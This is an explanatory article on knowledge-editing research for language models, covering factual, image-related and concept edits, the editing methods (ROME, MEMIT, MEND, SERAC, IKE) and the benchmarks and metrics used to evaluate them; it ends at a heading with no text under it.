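# Editing what AI models see, how they define concepts and what personality they show: studies by Huajun Chen's group

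## What is knowledge editing, and what did Huajun Chen's group try to edit besides facts?

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model's response on one chosen matter while leaving its other responses alone. A model's knowledge of the world comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. These stay fixed after training, so facts go out of date and mistakes persist. Retraining a large model to fix a handful of them is slow and expensive. Some editing methods instead alter part of the weights, some attach a memory to the model, and some only add text to the prompt, the model's input.

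Most early research on knowledge editing concerned single facts. Huajun Chen works at Zhejiang University in China on language models and knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities and the relations between them. In 2023 and 2024, Chen's group tried to use the same methods to change a model's answers about images, its definitions of concepts, and the personality it shows when it gives an opinion.

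One factual edit in CounterFact, a widely used set of test edits, changes the answer to the prompt "What is the twin city of Wellington? It is" from Sydney to Sheffield. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) prints this record next to one of its own to show how factual and conceptual edits differ. Researchers write an edit as a pair $(x_e, y_e)$, where in this example $x_e$ is the question about Wellington and $y_e$ is Sheffield. The new answer is deliberately false. A model initially gives a false answer a low score, which makes the edit harder but also means that if Sheffield appears afterwards, the edit almost certainly caused it.

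The group's survey of the field, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, gives a general definition. Write $\theta$ for the original model, $k$ for the piece of knowledge to change, and $F$ for the editing procedure. The edited model is then $\theta' = F(\theta, k)$, and it should satisfy two conditions:

$$\theta'(k) \neq \theta(k), \qquad \theta'(k') = \theta(k') \ \text{ for every } k' \neq k.$$

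The first condition requires the response to change but not to be correct, so a test has to specify the target response. The second can't be fully checked because it covers everything else the model can recall. It is also not obvious what counts as part of $k$, because facts depend on each other. The definition covers adding and erasing knowledge as well as replacing it.

Other techniques overlap with editing. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on new examples, can also change the answer about Wellington, but it risks overfitting to those examples and forgetting other things. Retrieval systems fetch documents and put them in the prompt, but the documents often contain irrelevant material, and Zhang and colleagues point out that developers get little control over exactly which information changes. What counts as editing also varies between studies. The concept study includes a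 restricted form of fine-tuning, and even a line of text in the prompt, among its editing methods, while the image study uses fine-tuning as a baseline to compare editing methods with.

### Three tests of an edit

The studies of images and concepts both build on tests from an earlier paper by the group, *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023). In the formulas below, $f_\theta$ is the model before the edit and $f_{\theta_e}$ is the model after it. The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all test cases.

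Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the very input that the researchers edited:

$$\text{Reliability} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_e,\,y_e)}\ \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x_e) = y_e\}.$$

The "argmax" selects the answer the model gives the highest probability. For Wellington, the model scores 1 if that answer is Sheffield.

Generality, which Wang and colleagues call generalization, is the same calculation over a set $R(x_e, y_e)$ of equivalent inputs, such as rewordings of the question:

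$$\text{Generality} = \mathbb{E}_{(x',\,y') \sim R(x_e,\,y_e)}\ \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x') = y'\}.$$

If a model answers Sheffield to one exact wording of a question but Sydney to every paraphrase, it has learned very little. Datasets differ in which wordings they treat as equivalent. The paraphrases in zsRE come from translating a question into another language and back. Instead of a paraphrase, the CounterFact record for Wellington has a sentence for the model to finish about the language spoken in Wellington's twin city. Strictly, that requires a further step of reasoning from the new fact, an ability researchers call portability and usually test separately.

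Locality is how often answers to unrelated inputs, the set $O(x_e, y_e)$, stay as they were:

$$\text{Locality} = \mathbb{E}_{(x',\,y') \sim O(x_e,\,y_e)}\ \mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x') = f_{\theta}(y \mid x')\}.$$

The record's locality question is about the twin city of Chicago. The edited model's answer is compared with its answer before the edit, not with the correct answer, so an old mistake that survives the edit counts as a success. An unedited model therefore has perfect locality and no reliability, which is why the scores have to be read together. Locality is also measured on a sample, so a high score shows only that the answers the researchers checked did not change, which is much weaker than the second condition in the definition.

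Models that take images need more versions of these tests. In *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) test generality separately with a reworded question and with a different picture of the same thing. They test locality separately with plain text questions and with unrelated questions about other images. Their printed formula for generality differs slightly from the one above because it compares the edited model's answer on the new input with its answer on the edited input, not with the target. Taken literally, the formula would pass a model that gave the same wrong answer to both inputs. The researchers avoid this in their scoring by checking the outputs against the correct labels, both for an exact match and for the share of correct tokens.

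### How the editing methods work

Modern language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward part that processes each token's representation. Several of the methods rely on the idea that the feed-forward parts work like a memory, in which a pattern in the input (a key) retrieves stored content (a value) that makes certain next words more likely.

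The simplest method is to fine-tune one layer, which means training the model further on the edit pair while changing only that layer's weights. Training adjusts these weights in small steps to reduce the loss $-\log P_\theta(y_e \mid x_e)$, which is large when the model gives Sheffield a low probability. Wang and colleagues stop training early to limit how far the weights move. Cheng and colleagues fine-tune either the last layer of the language model or the connector that passes image information to it.

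ROME first looks for the internal activations that matter to a fact, using causal tracing, which runs the model three times. The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the tokens for Wellington, which makes Sydney less probable. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal activation from the normal run. If the probability of Sydney recovers, that activation was important to the answer. ROME then rewrites the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the key for Wellington retrieves a value that leads to Sheffield.

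MEMIT finds its target the same way as ROME but spreads the change over several layers. It can also edit many facts at once, while ROME edits one at a time.

Researchers have not settled how literally to take the idea that a model stores a fact in a particular place. Zhang and colleagues found that tracing tends to pick out areas tied to the entity (Wellington, say) rather than the whole fact, and they cite researchers who doubt that feed-forward neurons store knowledge in any ordinary sense. Editing a given layer may work even if the fact isn't stored there.

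Knowledge Editor uses a second neural network to predict how the main model's weights should change for each new edit. Researchers train this network beforehand on many example edits, with a constraint that discourages side effects.

MEND also trains a second network, but that network's task is easier. It takes the gradient, the change ordinary fine-tuning would make to the weights, and learns to turn it into a better change. A full gradient is as large as the weight matrix, so MEND uses a compressed form. In the simplest case, this is one column and one row of numbers whose product is the full gradient. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Both Knowledge Editor and MEND work less well when many edits arrive together, because they don't account for conflicts between the edits.

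SERAC leaves the main model unchanged and adds a memory that stores the edits, a classifier that judges whether a new input falls within the scope of one of them, and a small extra model. A question about Wellington's twin city should match the stored edit, and the small model then answers using that edit. A question about Chicago should match no edit and go to the main model. If the classifier sets the scope too broadly, the small model will answer questions unrelated to any edit.

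In-context knowledge editing (IKE) puts the new fact in the prompt along with worked examples from a training set. Some examples repeat a new fact, some apply one to a related question, and some show an unrelated question keeping its old answer. IKE picks the examples most similar to the current edit and places the closest ones last, next to the question. The examples are meant to teach the model when to use the new fact and when to ignore it.

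PROMPT leaves out the examples. In the concept study, it consists of one line stating the new definition, followed by the ordinary question. To edit "military person", for instance, the researchers first state that a military person is someone who rides in horse races, then ask the model to complete "The definition of military person is".

| Method | Changes the main model's weights | Needs a separately trained network | Studies that test it |
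|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | Yes | No | Images, concepts |
| ROME | Yes | No | Concepts |
| MEMIT | Yes | No | Concepts |
| Knowledge Editor | Yes | Yes | Images |
| MEND | Yes | Yes | Images, personality |
| SERAC | No | Yes | Images, personality |
| IKE | No | No | Images, personality |
| PROMPT | No | No | Concepts, personality |

An edit to the weights stays in the model, whereas the old answer comes back if the prompt text or the memory is removed. Zhang and colleagues regard weight edits as more permanent because a user who obtains the weights cannot simply skip them (though the same user could presumably edit the fact back). However, weight edits have side effects that nobody yet knows how to control. This is still a problem when editing personality. Zheng, Yang and colleagues report in *DPN-LE* that most existing methods alter large numbers of neurons and noticeably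 damage the model's performance.

### Who wrote the three studies, and why

The image study introduced a benchmark called MMEdit. Cheng and colleagues published it in December 2023 in the main proceedings of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The concept study introduced ConceptEdit, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to the main proceedings. Chen is the second-to-last author of both papers, and Ningyu Zhang is the last. The corresponding author is Zhang on the image study and Chen on the concept study. The personality study, with its benchmark PersonalityEdit, first appeared as a preprint in October 2023. Chen is the last author of that version and one of its corresponding authors, but is not an author of the later version. Zhang is also a co-author of the personality study.

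The papers are evidence of what the group worked on, not statements of Chen's personal opinions about AI risk. The later version of the personality paper is not Chen's work.

The group had a different reason for each step beyond facts. With images, they were concerned that an error can begin before the language model processes anything. A multimodal model here means a language model joined to a vision module that turns a picture into input for it. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a model that mistakes a barrier for a ladder, and they compare such errors to those of a colour-blind person, who has trouble with seeing rather than speaking. If the fault is in the vision module, correcting the language model may only hide it. The group therefore tested edits on each part separately and found the vision module harder to edit.

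Wang and colleagues proposed editing concepts because correcting facts one by one is slow and ignores the relations between them. They draw on research on human learning, which suggests that people can revise many beliefs at once by revising a concept. For example, someone who accepts a new definition of Camelidae, the family that includes llamas and alpacas, may have to stop counting llamas as members. In their notation, a concept is a pair $C = (c, d)$ of a name and a definition, and an edit keeps the name but changes the definition, giving $C^* = (c, d^*)$. This fits the usual edit pair, with the name in $x_e$ and the new definition in $y_e$. It fits the idea of locality less well, because a statement about a llama ought to change even though it is not a paraphrase of the definition of Camelidae. In the experiments, such statements mostly did not change.

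The group named personalisation and the analysis of safety as reasons for editing personality. The edit should change how a model responds when it gives its opinion on one topic, and leave its opinions on other topics the same. Of the three kinds of edit, this is the furthest from a factual one. Wellington has one listed twin city in the test, but many different sentences could express an agreeable opinion about the same singer, so comparing the output with one target string is a poor test. The researchers wrote that they do not know whether language models have a personality, and that their task only simulates changes in behaviour.

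## Can editing correct what a model says about an image?

Editing can usually correct a model's answer to one question about one picture. But the edited model often fails to apply the correction to related questions, and with many methods, earlier corrections fade as later ones accumulate.

### Where the mistake begins

In Cheng and colleagues' example, a model mistakes a barrier for a ladder. The error may come from the vision module, if it turned the picture into a representation that resembles a ladder, or from the language model, if the representation was good enough but the language model picked the wrong word. Both parts can also contribute to the same mistake.

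If the vision module is at fault but an editor teaches the language model to answer "barrier" whenever it receives that representation, the model may start calling real ladders barriers. The edit would pass a reliability test, and a locality test would catch the problem only if the test included pictures of ladders.

The study used two models that are now old, BLIP-2 OPT (3.8 billion parameters) and MiniGPT-4 (7.3 billion). In BLIP-2 OPT, an image encoder feeds a small network called the Q-Former, which passes image information to the language model OPT. MiniGPT-4 has a similar vision module, and one extra layer connects it to a different language model, Vicuna.

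### How Cheng and colleagues built MMEdit

MMEdit has two tasks: answering questions about pictures and writing captions for them. The researchers took the edits from cases that BLIP-2 OPT got wrong in two existing datasets, VQAv2 and COCO Caption. These edits replace a wrong answer with a right one, unlike the Wellington edit in CounterFact. There are 6,346 training edits and 2,093 test edits for questions, and 2,849 training edits and 1,000 test edits for captions. Methods such as MEND need the training edits to train their second network.

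To test generality, the researchers had the language model ChatGLM reword the questions. It did badly with the short caption prompts, so they wrote 20 of those by hand and swapped them in at random. They made new pictures by giving COCO's captions to the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph contains, so a generated picture may lack the detail the question is about.

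Two more sets test locality, one with 4,289 text-only questions from the Natural Questions dataset and the other with 5,046 questions about unrelated images from OK-VQA.

Exact match and token accuracy, the study's two scores for reliability, can differ widely. If a caption has ten tokens and the model gets nine right, it scores 0 on exact match and 90% on token accuracy. The gap is widest for captions because they are longer. Before editing, BLIP-2 OPT scored 0% on exact match and 13.3% on token accuracy for the captioning edits. Token accuracy also overstates how well a method works when the test supplies the correct earlier tokens.

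### High reliability, at a price

The results for BLIP-2 OPT, in per cent, show how misleading reliability can be by itself.

| Method | Questions: exact match | Questions: text locality | Questions: image locality | Captions: exact match | Captions: token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the connector | 60.6 | 100.0 | 8.5 | 18.9 | 79.3 |
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 57.7 | 21.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 | 61.1 |
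| Knowledge Editor | 85.3 | 90.3 | 52.5 | 0.3 | 50.5 |
| IKE | 99.7 | 48.8 | 2.5 | 93.8 | 96.7 |
| SERAC | 99.9 | 100.0 | 2.9 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| MEND | 98.5 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 96.1 |

SERAC and IKE corrected almost every answer, but fewer than 3% of the answers to unrelated image questions stayed the same, even though neither method changes the model's weights. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any constraint to keep those answers unchanged. IKE puts worked examples in the prompt, where they can affect the answer to any question. SERAC's answers to unrelated text questions all stayed the same, so its classifier presumably recognised unrelated text but treated nearly every image question as a match for the stored edit.

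MEND was the only method with both high reliability and high image locality, meaning that answers about unrelated images stayed the same. Results were similar on MiniGPT-4, where MEND scored 96.2% on exact match and kept 81.1% of answers about unrelated images, while SERAC kept 5.5% and IKE kept 3.7%.

Captioning was harder for most methods. On BLIP-2, MEND's exact match fell to 80.0% and its image locality to 70.8%, while Knowledge Editor reproduced only 0.3% of the target captions. Knowledge Editor scored below both kinds of fine-tuning there, on both exact match and token accuracy, which contradicts the paper's remark that every editing method beat fine-tuning on reliability. The learning rate, rather than the method, may explain this result, since Knowledge Editor reached 75.5% on MiniGPT-4's captions, where the researchers trained it with a rate 50 times higher.

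The researchers compared generality across pictures only for MiniGPT-4's question answering. Methods generally did worse on new pictures than on new wordings. The memory-based methods did best on new pictures, but a method will also do well on that test if it applies its edit to almost any image, relevant or not.

### Is the vision module harder to edit?

Cheng and colleagues used MEND to edit BLIP-2's language model and its Q-Former separately. Reliability was 99.4% for the language model and 65.2% for the Q-Former. The 99.4% is evidently token accuracy, since it equals MEND's token accuracy in the main results, where its exact match is 98.5%.

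Their explanation is that changing the last layer of the language model acts directly on the output, whereas changing the vision module alters only the language model's input. They add that the two parts may store different knowledge. They offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

In the study's own fine-tuning results, however, tuning the connector beat tuning the last language layer by exact match on both tasks and both models, though sometimes by only a few points. So how hard a part is to edit may depend as much on the editing method as on the part itself. The comparison also covers only the connector, so we can learn little from it about the image encoder, where a misreading of a barrier might start.

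In the later *M2Edit*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) did edit the encoder. They searched for the most effective layer to edit in each of three parts (the image encoder, the connector and the language model) and then changed all three layers. They tested this on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 with knowledge about entities, relations and actions. Image generality was 4.4 to 10.8 points higher than with the best earlier method in each setting. For entities on BLIP-2, it was 76.2%, compared with 67.4% for MEND. The best layers also differed with the type of knowledge. This supports the idea that a fault can lie in several places, although the best layer to edit is not necessarily where the fault began.

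### Real photographs and harder questions

Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *VLKEB*, criticized MMEdit for the quality of its synthetic test images and for not testing whether a model applies what it has learned. Their benchmark takes images from a knowledge graph that links pictures to entities, and it adds a test of this ability, called portability, to the usual three tests. They ran it on five models.

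*MC-MKE* (2024) makes a different criticism of earlier benchmarks, that they neglected how multimodal knowledge is organised. It treats recognising something in a picture and knowing a fact about it as separate pieces of knowledge, and tests whether the two remain consistent after an edit. In the barrier example, recognising that the picture shows a barrier is separate from what the model knows about barriers.

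VLKEB soon stopped being difficult. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *MMKE-Bench* that plain fine-tuning took the model LLaVA to 99.6% reliability and 95.5% image generality on it. Their replacement benchmark has 8,363 images and 2,940 pieces of knowledge described in ordinary sentences. It covers facts about entities, personal information about a user, and the meaning of gestures and actions. One edit swaps the picture of a football referee's offside signal for the substitution signal and moves the restart to the penalty spot. A portability question then shows two officials making different signals and asks what colour top the one signalling offside is wearing.

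Scores were much lower on this benchmark. IKE was the most reliable method, but its average token accuracy on image questions was 38.3% with BLIP-2 and 54.5% with MiniGPT-4. The best average portability was 16.1% with BLIP-2 and 25.4% with MiniGPT-4.

With BLIP-2, SERAC now kept over 99% of unrelated image answers, a reversal of its earlier weakness. Du and colleagues suggest this may reflect accurate retrieval. But on text questions about edited entities, SERAC scored 20.9%, the same as fine-tuning the connector, which cannot affect answers that involve no image. SERAC therefore seems to have left those answers almost unchanged, and a method that rarely applies its edits can easily preserve nearly all unrelated answers.

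### CulturalBind: recognising a thing without using the knowledge

In October 2026, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues repeated both criticisms of MMEdit and tested newer models in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*. Their benchmark, CulturalBind, has 3,216 images of 1,090 concepts, such as dishes, instruments and festivals, from 14 regions. One concept is the nadaswaram, a wind instrument common at weddings in parts of India. The aim is for a model to recognise the category, so a test of image generality shows a different nadaswaram in a different setting.

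Before editing anything, the researchers checked what models already knew. GPT-5.2 could describe 90.5% of the concepts from their names but scored only 44.6% when it had to recognise them in pictures. Larger models were little better at recognition. Between the Qwen3-VL models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, the description score rose by 21 points and the recognition score by less than 2.

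The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL answered 32.4% of encyclopedic questions correctly when they named the concept. Adding a picture raised the score slightly, to 34.5%, but when the researchers then replaced the name with a phrase such as "this wind instrument", it fell to 23.9%. In many of these cases, the language model has the knowledge but cannot use it when it has to identify the concept from the picture.

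For the editing tests, Nikandrou and colleagues used only concepts that each model had failed to recognise, between 796 and 871 per model, so the new answer was always true. They avoided false targets because relabelling a nadaswaram as an oboe, for example, makes it unclear how the model should label a real oboe. To test locality, they chose unrelated questions and images that resembled the edited ones, which is a stricter test than a random sample.

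Two of the methods are new here. GRACE stores a replacement activation for each edit and uses it only when a new input produces almost the same activation as the original. WISE, which Chen and Ningyu Zhang co-wrote in 2024, keeps an edited copy of one layer and routes each input to either the copy or the original. These are the single-edit results for the smallest model, Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, in per cent:

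| Method | Reliability | Image generality | Image locality | Image portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the connector | 98.5 | 25.1 | 77.7 | 16.0 |
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 100.0 | 63.4 | 84.2 | 14.1 |
| IKE | 99.7 | 99.8 | 31.7 | 17.4 |
| MEND | 92.3 | 85.9 | 82.3 | 12.5 |
| GRACE | 99.5 | 4.6 | 97.4 | 15.0 |
| WISE, routing by text | 100.0 | 98.1 | 38.4 | 8.0 |

Reliability was also high on the other two models, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Much of the pattern in MMEdit's results also recurred: IKE's edits spread too widely, and MEND struck one of the better balances. Fine-tuning the connector corrected the answer for the image used in the edit, but the correction mostly failed to carry over to other images, with image generality of only 22.5% to 25.1% across the three models.

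Portability was poor everywhere, between 7% and 28%. The researchers measured it in two directions. For image portability, they asked for an encyclopedic fact about the thing in the edited picture, such as where people play this instrument at weddings. For text portability, they asked what the thing looks like without showing a picture.

The text scores show almno improvement from editing. Text-only questions bypass the connector, so tuning it doesn't change the answers, and its scores of 15.7%, 21.3% and 22.0% on the three models are the same as an unedited model's. No other method beat those scores by more than 0.1 points, and some did considerably worse.

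Individual answers show the same pattern. Of 448 image-portability answers from the smallest model, 396 were unchanged after editing, 23 became right and 29 became wrong. The model had learned to attach a name to a picture but did not use the name to retrieve facts it already had.

Nikandrou and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the image scores. Other researchers have found that information about what a picture shows can become available only after the layers that recall facts. Most of the methods edit the second half of the language model, which would correct the name without helping recall. Editing the connector should avoid this problem, but it raised image portability by only 2 to 5 points over tuning the last language layer, so the timing of the layers is at best part of the explanation.

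### Do text edits change the pictures a model draws?

A related gap appears in models that generate images as well as text. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, edited facts through text and asked for a picture. For instance, if an edit makes the model say that apples are blue, a request for an apple should produce a blue one. Their benchmark has 2,971 edit subjects, and the image prompts never reveal the new answer. Another model judged whether each picture showed the edited fact.

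The best text success rate was about 92%, while the best overall score for pictures was 18.5%. The text measure is generous because it checks only the first token of the new answer, but the gap is still large.

Asking the edited model to state the relevant fact in words before drawing improved the picture score for every combination of model and method, by up to 18.6 points. So the edit was often present in the model but did not reach the image generator. Gao and colleagues measured how much an edit shifted the signal the generator receives and found only small changes. In Ovis-U1, the model that gained most, writing out the fact first made the shift more than eight times as large, but the model's best picture score was still only 28.3%.

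### Many edits in a row

MMEdit tested one edit at a time, whereas a model in use would need repeated corrections. Nikandrou and colleagues applied up to 250 edits one after another, in five random orders, and performance dropped sharply within the first 50. After 250 edits, the performance of fine-tuning the last language layer was near zero on both Qwen3-VL models. GRACE appeared stable on average only because it didn't change unrelated answers.

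The methods failed in different ways. On the smallest model, fine-tuning the connector gave 53.6% reliability on the most recent quarter of the edits and 8.8% on the earliest, which is ordinary forgetting. WISE with text routing did poorly on both, scoring 24.8% on the most recent quarter and 29.6% on the earliest, probably because the stored edits interfered with each other.

The researchers left IKE and MEND out of this test. IKE cannot accumulate edits, and MEND's second network learns from the model's original weights, while each edit moves the model further from them. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for the failure of its own MEND-style editor, whose scores fell to near zero after 10 edits. MEND came out best in 2023, but it is among the worst methods for repeated edits. Li, Zhang and colleagues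 (2026) found in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* that MEND's reliability with BLIP-2 on MMEdit's questions was down to 1% after 100 edits.

Methods designed for repeated editing do far better. In the same test, M-ORE and Li and colleagues' own ScopeEdit still had about 99% reliability after 100 edits and kept over 96% of unrelated image answers. Both use a record of past edits to limit how each new one changes the weights. In *DSCA*, Das and Jena (2026) freeze the base model's weights and report success above 95% after 1,000 edits. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) proposes storing each edit outside the model and checking whether it applies to the question being asked.

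CulturalBind included none of these specialised methods, so the steep decline in its results doesn't show that repeated editing must fail. The scores on MMEdit's data don't show whether corrections spread to related facts, because MMEdit doesn't test this. Li and colleagues found problems even with simpler kinds of spread. They checked M-ORE's successful edits to LLaVA on reworded questions, altered pictures and unrelated inputs. Only 62.2% of the edits worked as intended, while 28.6% did not spread far enough, 7.2% changed unrelated answers, and 2.0% did both.

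Larger updates are harder still. For *MMKU-Bench*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 25,000 pieces of changed or new knowledge and tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. After editing with GRACE or WISE, the models gave the new answer less than 7% of the time. Full fine-tuning achieved 35% to 38% on changed facts, but it damaged other abilities. One model's score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, fell from 89.6 to 49.9. Putting a passage with the right answer in the prompt worked best, at 67% to 69% on changed facts.

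## Does redefining a concept change what the model says about its instances?

Usually it does not. After an edit, a model can often give the concept's new definition, but it still mostly classifies the same things as instances of the concept.

The dataset of Wang and colleagues defines a "military person" as one of "those who serve as part of an organized armed military force". One edit keeps the name but replaces this definition with that of a jockey, "someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing". Earle Wheeler, an American general, is on the dataset's list of military persons. An edited model that applies the new definition should say that Wheeler is not a military person, because he was not a jockey.

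### How ConceptEdit tests this

The concepts come from the DBpedia ontology, a tree of categories. Wang and colleagues started with 783 categories, dropped those without instances, took definitions from Wikidata, and reviewed the definitions by hand. This left 452 concepts with 8,767 instances.

Each concept has two possible replacement definitions. One comes from a concept in the same superclass (the same broad branch of the tree), as with the jockey. The other comes from a concept in a different superclass. For "military person", this is the definition of a settlement, "place of any size, in which people live". The researchers expected same-superclass edits to be easier.

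The instance lists contain some errors. The list for "military person" includes an infantry regiment and a civil war. The researchers did screen the instances before any edit, by asking each model whether each one belonged to the concept. If a model recognised none of them, the researchers had it suggest one of its own.

Instance Change compares the model's answers before and after the edit:

$$\text{Instance Change} = \mathbb{I}\big(I_{\theta}(t \in C) - I_{\theta_e}(t \in C^*)\big)$$

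Here $t$ is the instance, $C$ is the original concept and $C^*$ is the redefined one. $I$ is 1 if the model classifies the instance as belonging to the concept and 0 if it classifies it as not belonging. A switch from belonging to not belonging counts as 1, and no change counts as 0. The outer $\mathbb{I}$ would normally allow only 0 or 1, but some reported scores are negative, so the researchers must have averaged the difference itself, counting the reverse switch as −1.

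Concept Consistency scores the definition that the edited model writes:

$$H(g, d^*, d) \in \{1, 0, -1\}$$

GPT-4 gives the written definition $g$ a score of 1 if it is closer to the new definition $d^*$, −1 if it is closer to the old definition $d$, and 0 if it resembles neither. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 disagreed with a human judge on three of 50 outputs.

The researchers restored the original model before each new edit, so the main results don't reflect damage that builds up over many edits.

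### Definitions changed, but classifications mostly did not

These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with same-superclass replacements, in per cent:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 89.6 | 84.5 | 0.66 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 70.9 | 92.8 | 32.7 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 78.5 | 89.9 | 30.8 |
| PROMPT | 89.2 | 87.4 | 76.9 | 3.8 |

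Fine-tuning had perfect reliability and did well on reworded requests for the definition, but it moved almost no instances out of their concept. Its Instance Change score of 0.66% is 3 concepts out of 452, while ROME's 32.7% is 148. Every Instance Change score in the paper is, after rounding, a multiple of 1/452, so the researchers seem to have tested one instance per concept, not all 8,767 instances.

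On Mistral-7B, fine-tuning again had 100% reliability, and its Instance Change was exactly 0.0. MEMIT had the highest score on that model, at 16.8%.

PROMPT scores low even though the new definition is in the prompt when the model answers. The two worked examples after the definition use categories in their ordinary sense, which may encourage the model to keep using the ordinary meaning of "military person" too.

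On GPT-J, PROMPT scored −18.1%, so more answers switched from no to yes than from yes to no. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the instances that models had to suggest themselves. GPT-J sometimes answered no before the edit when asked whether its own suggestion was an instance of the concept, then yes afterwards, so those answers don't show whether the new definition worked.

Fine-tuning LLaMA-2 also gave the best Concept Consistency of any method but the lowest Instance Change, which shows how much the two abilities can differ. After fine-tuning, 366 of the definitions that the model wrote were closer to the new definition, and 71 were closer to the old one.

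### Does a "no" mean that the model is using the new definition?

Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether editing a concept should change what the model says about its instances. They warn in the abstract that editing can "distort the related instantial knowledge" and lead to poor performance, but in the results table they mark a higher Instance Change as better. The table makes more sense, since a general should stop counting as a "military person" once that term means a jockey. However, a change is a success only if the new definition caused it.

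The edit could instead have damaged the model's understanding of the term "military person", or made it more likely to answer no to any question about categories. Instance Change can't distinguish between these possibilities because it covers only instances of the old concept. The researchers did not check whether the model now classifies jockeys as military persons, as it should if it uses the new definition. Nor did they check whether it still places Wheeler in other categories, such as "person". Their locality test checks the model's definitions of unrelated concepts, such as bacteria, so it could miss damage to the model's ability to classify.

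The different-superclass results also give some reason to doubt that the model reasons from the new definition. A general could in principle be a jockey but could not be a settlement, so a model that reasoned from the definition might answer "no" more often after the settlement edit than after the jockey edit. ROME's score on LLaMA-2 was only slightly higher for different-superclass edits, 34.5% compared with 32.7%. This is weak evidence, because few instances would fit the new definition in either case.

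Redefining a concept could plausibly damage related knowledge. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) edited knowledge at different levels of a hierarchy and found that edits can unintentionally alter related items, especially edits near the top. They edited facts rather than definitions, but a concept also sits above its instances in a hierarchy.

### Tracing where the model processes a concept

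Wang and colleagues applied causal tracing, which ROME uses to find its target, to LLaMA-2 to look for a reason why definitions change more easily than classifications. They put the noise on the tokens for either an instance or a concept, and scored each activation by how much restoring it raised the probability $P$ of the target words:

$$\text{Indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}$$

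When the model had to name an instance's category, feed-forward parts mattered most early in processing and attention mattered most late. When it had to define a concept, both mattered early. When the prompt asked whether an instance belonged to a concept, attention had its strongest effects in roughly the first ten of the model's 32 layers. The researchers suggest this could explain why ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite feed-forward weights, are better at changing definitions than classifications.

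Two examples are weak evidence for this conclusion. The main analysis covers "publisher", averaged over its instances, and the appendix adds "school", which gave a similar pattern. Both are kinds of organisation, so the pattern may differ for animals, places or people. The researchers also did not test whether editing the early attention layers would change more classifications. The type of layer can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning and ROME both changed feed-forward weights but had very different Instance Change scores in their experiments.

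### Why a perfect score can go with a wrong definition

Reliability scores a definition one token at a time, using a method called teacher forcing. The test gives the model the correct earlier words and checks its top choice for the next one. After "someone who rides horses in", for example, the top choice should be "horse". When a model writes freely, it continues from its own words, so one early mistake can change everything after it.

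When reliability is perfect, teacher forcing alone can't explain a wrong definition, because a model that always writes its top choice will reproduce the whole target. But models often sample, meaning they sometimes pick a less likely token, and Wang and colleagues give this as one cause of the mismatch. Their definitions average about 13 tokens. If the correct token is always the top choice, with a probability of 95%, reliability is 100%, but a sampled definition will match the target exactly only about half the time, since $0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$.

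After an edit, the model's definition can be worded differently from the target and still mean the same thing, but some definitions were completely wrong. One edit changed a concept's definition from a kind of prison camp to an asteroid, but the model then described a film from 1945. Concept Consistency can detect such failures because it judges text the model writes freely.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that the usual tests inflate the scores of factual edits too. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and edited each model on questions it had answered wrongly. They then scored the edited models as in ordinary question answering. The prompt included task instructions, the model wrote freely until it stopped, and another language model judged the answer.

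Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat under these conditions, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. The fine-tuning variant used in ConceptEdit fell from 100% to 61.1%, and ROME fell from 95.5% to 58.5%.

Yang and colleagues changed the test conditions one at a time on Llama-3-8B. With a bare question as the prompt, removing teacher forcing made little difference to some methods. Fine-tuning still scored 100%, and ROME fell from 98.5% to 96.7%. Cutting off each answer at the length of the correct one hid far more errors. When the researchers let the answers run on, fine-tuning fell from 100% to 20.2%, and ROME from 95.4% to 47.8%. Models often gave the right answer, then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. Removing teacher forcing mattered more when the prompt included task instructions, lowering fine-tuning's score from 93.7% to 80.0%.

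These questions have short answers, so the drop may be larger or smaller for definitions. But ConceptEdit's reliability scores also don't count anything the model writes after the last word of the target, so they probably overstate how often a user would see a correct definition.

### Has the model learned a meaning or a shortcut?

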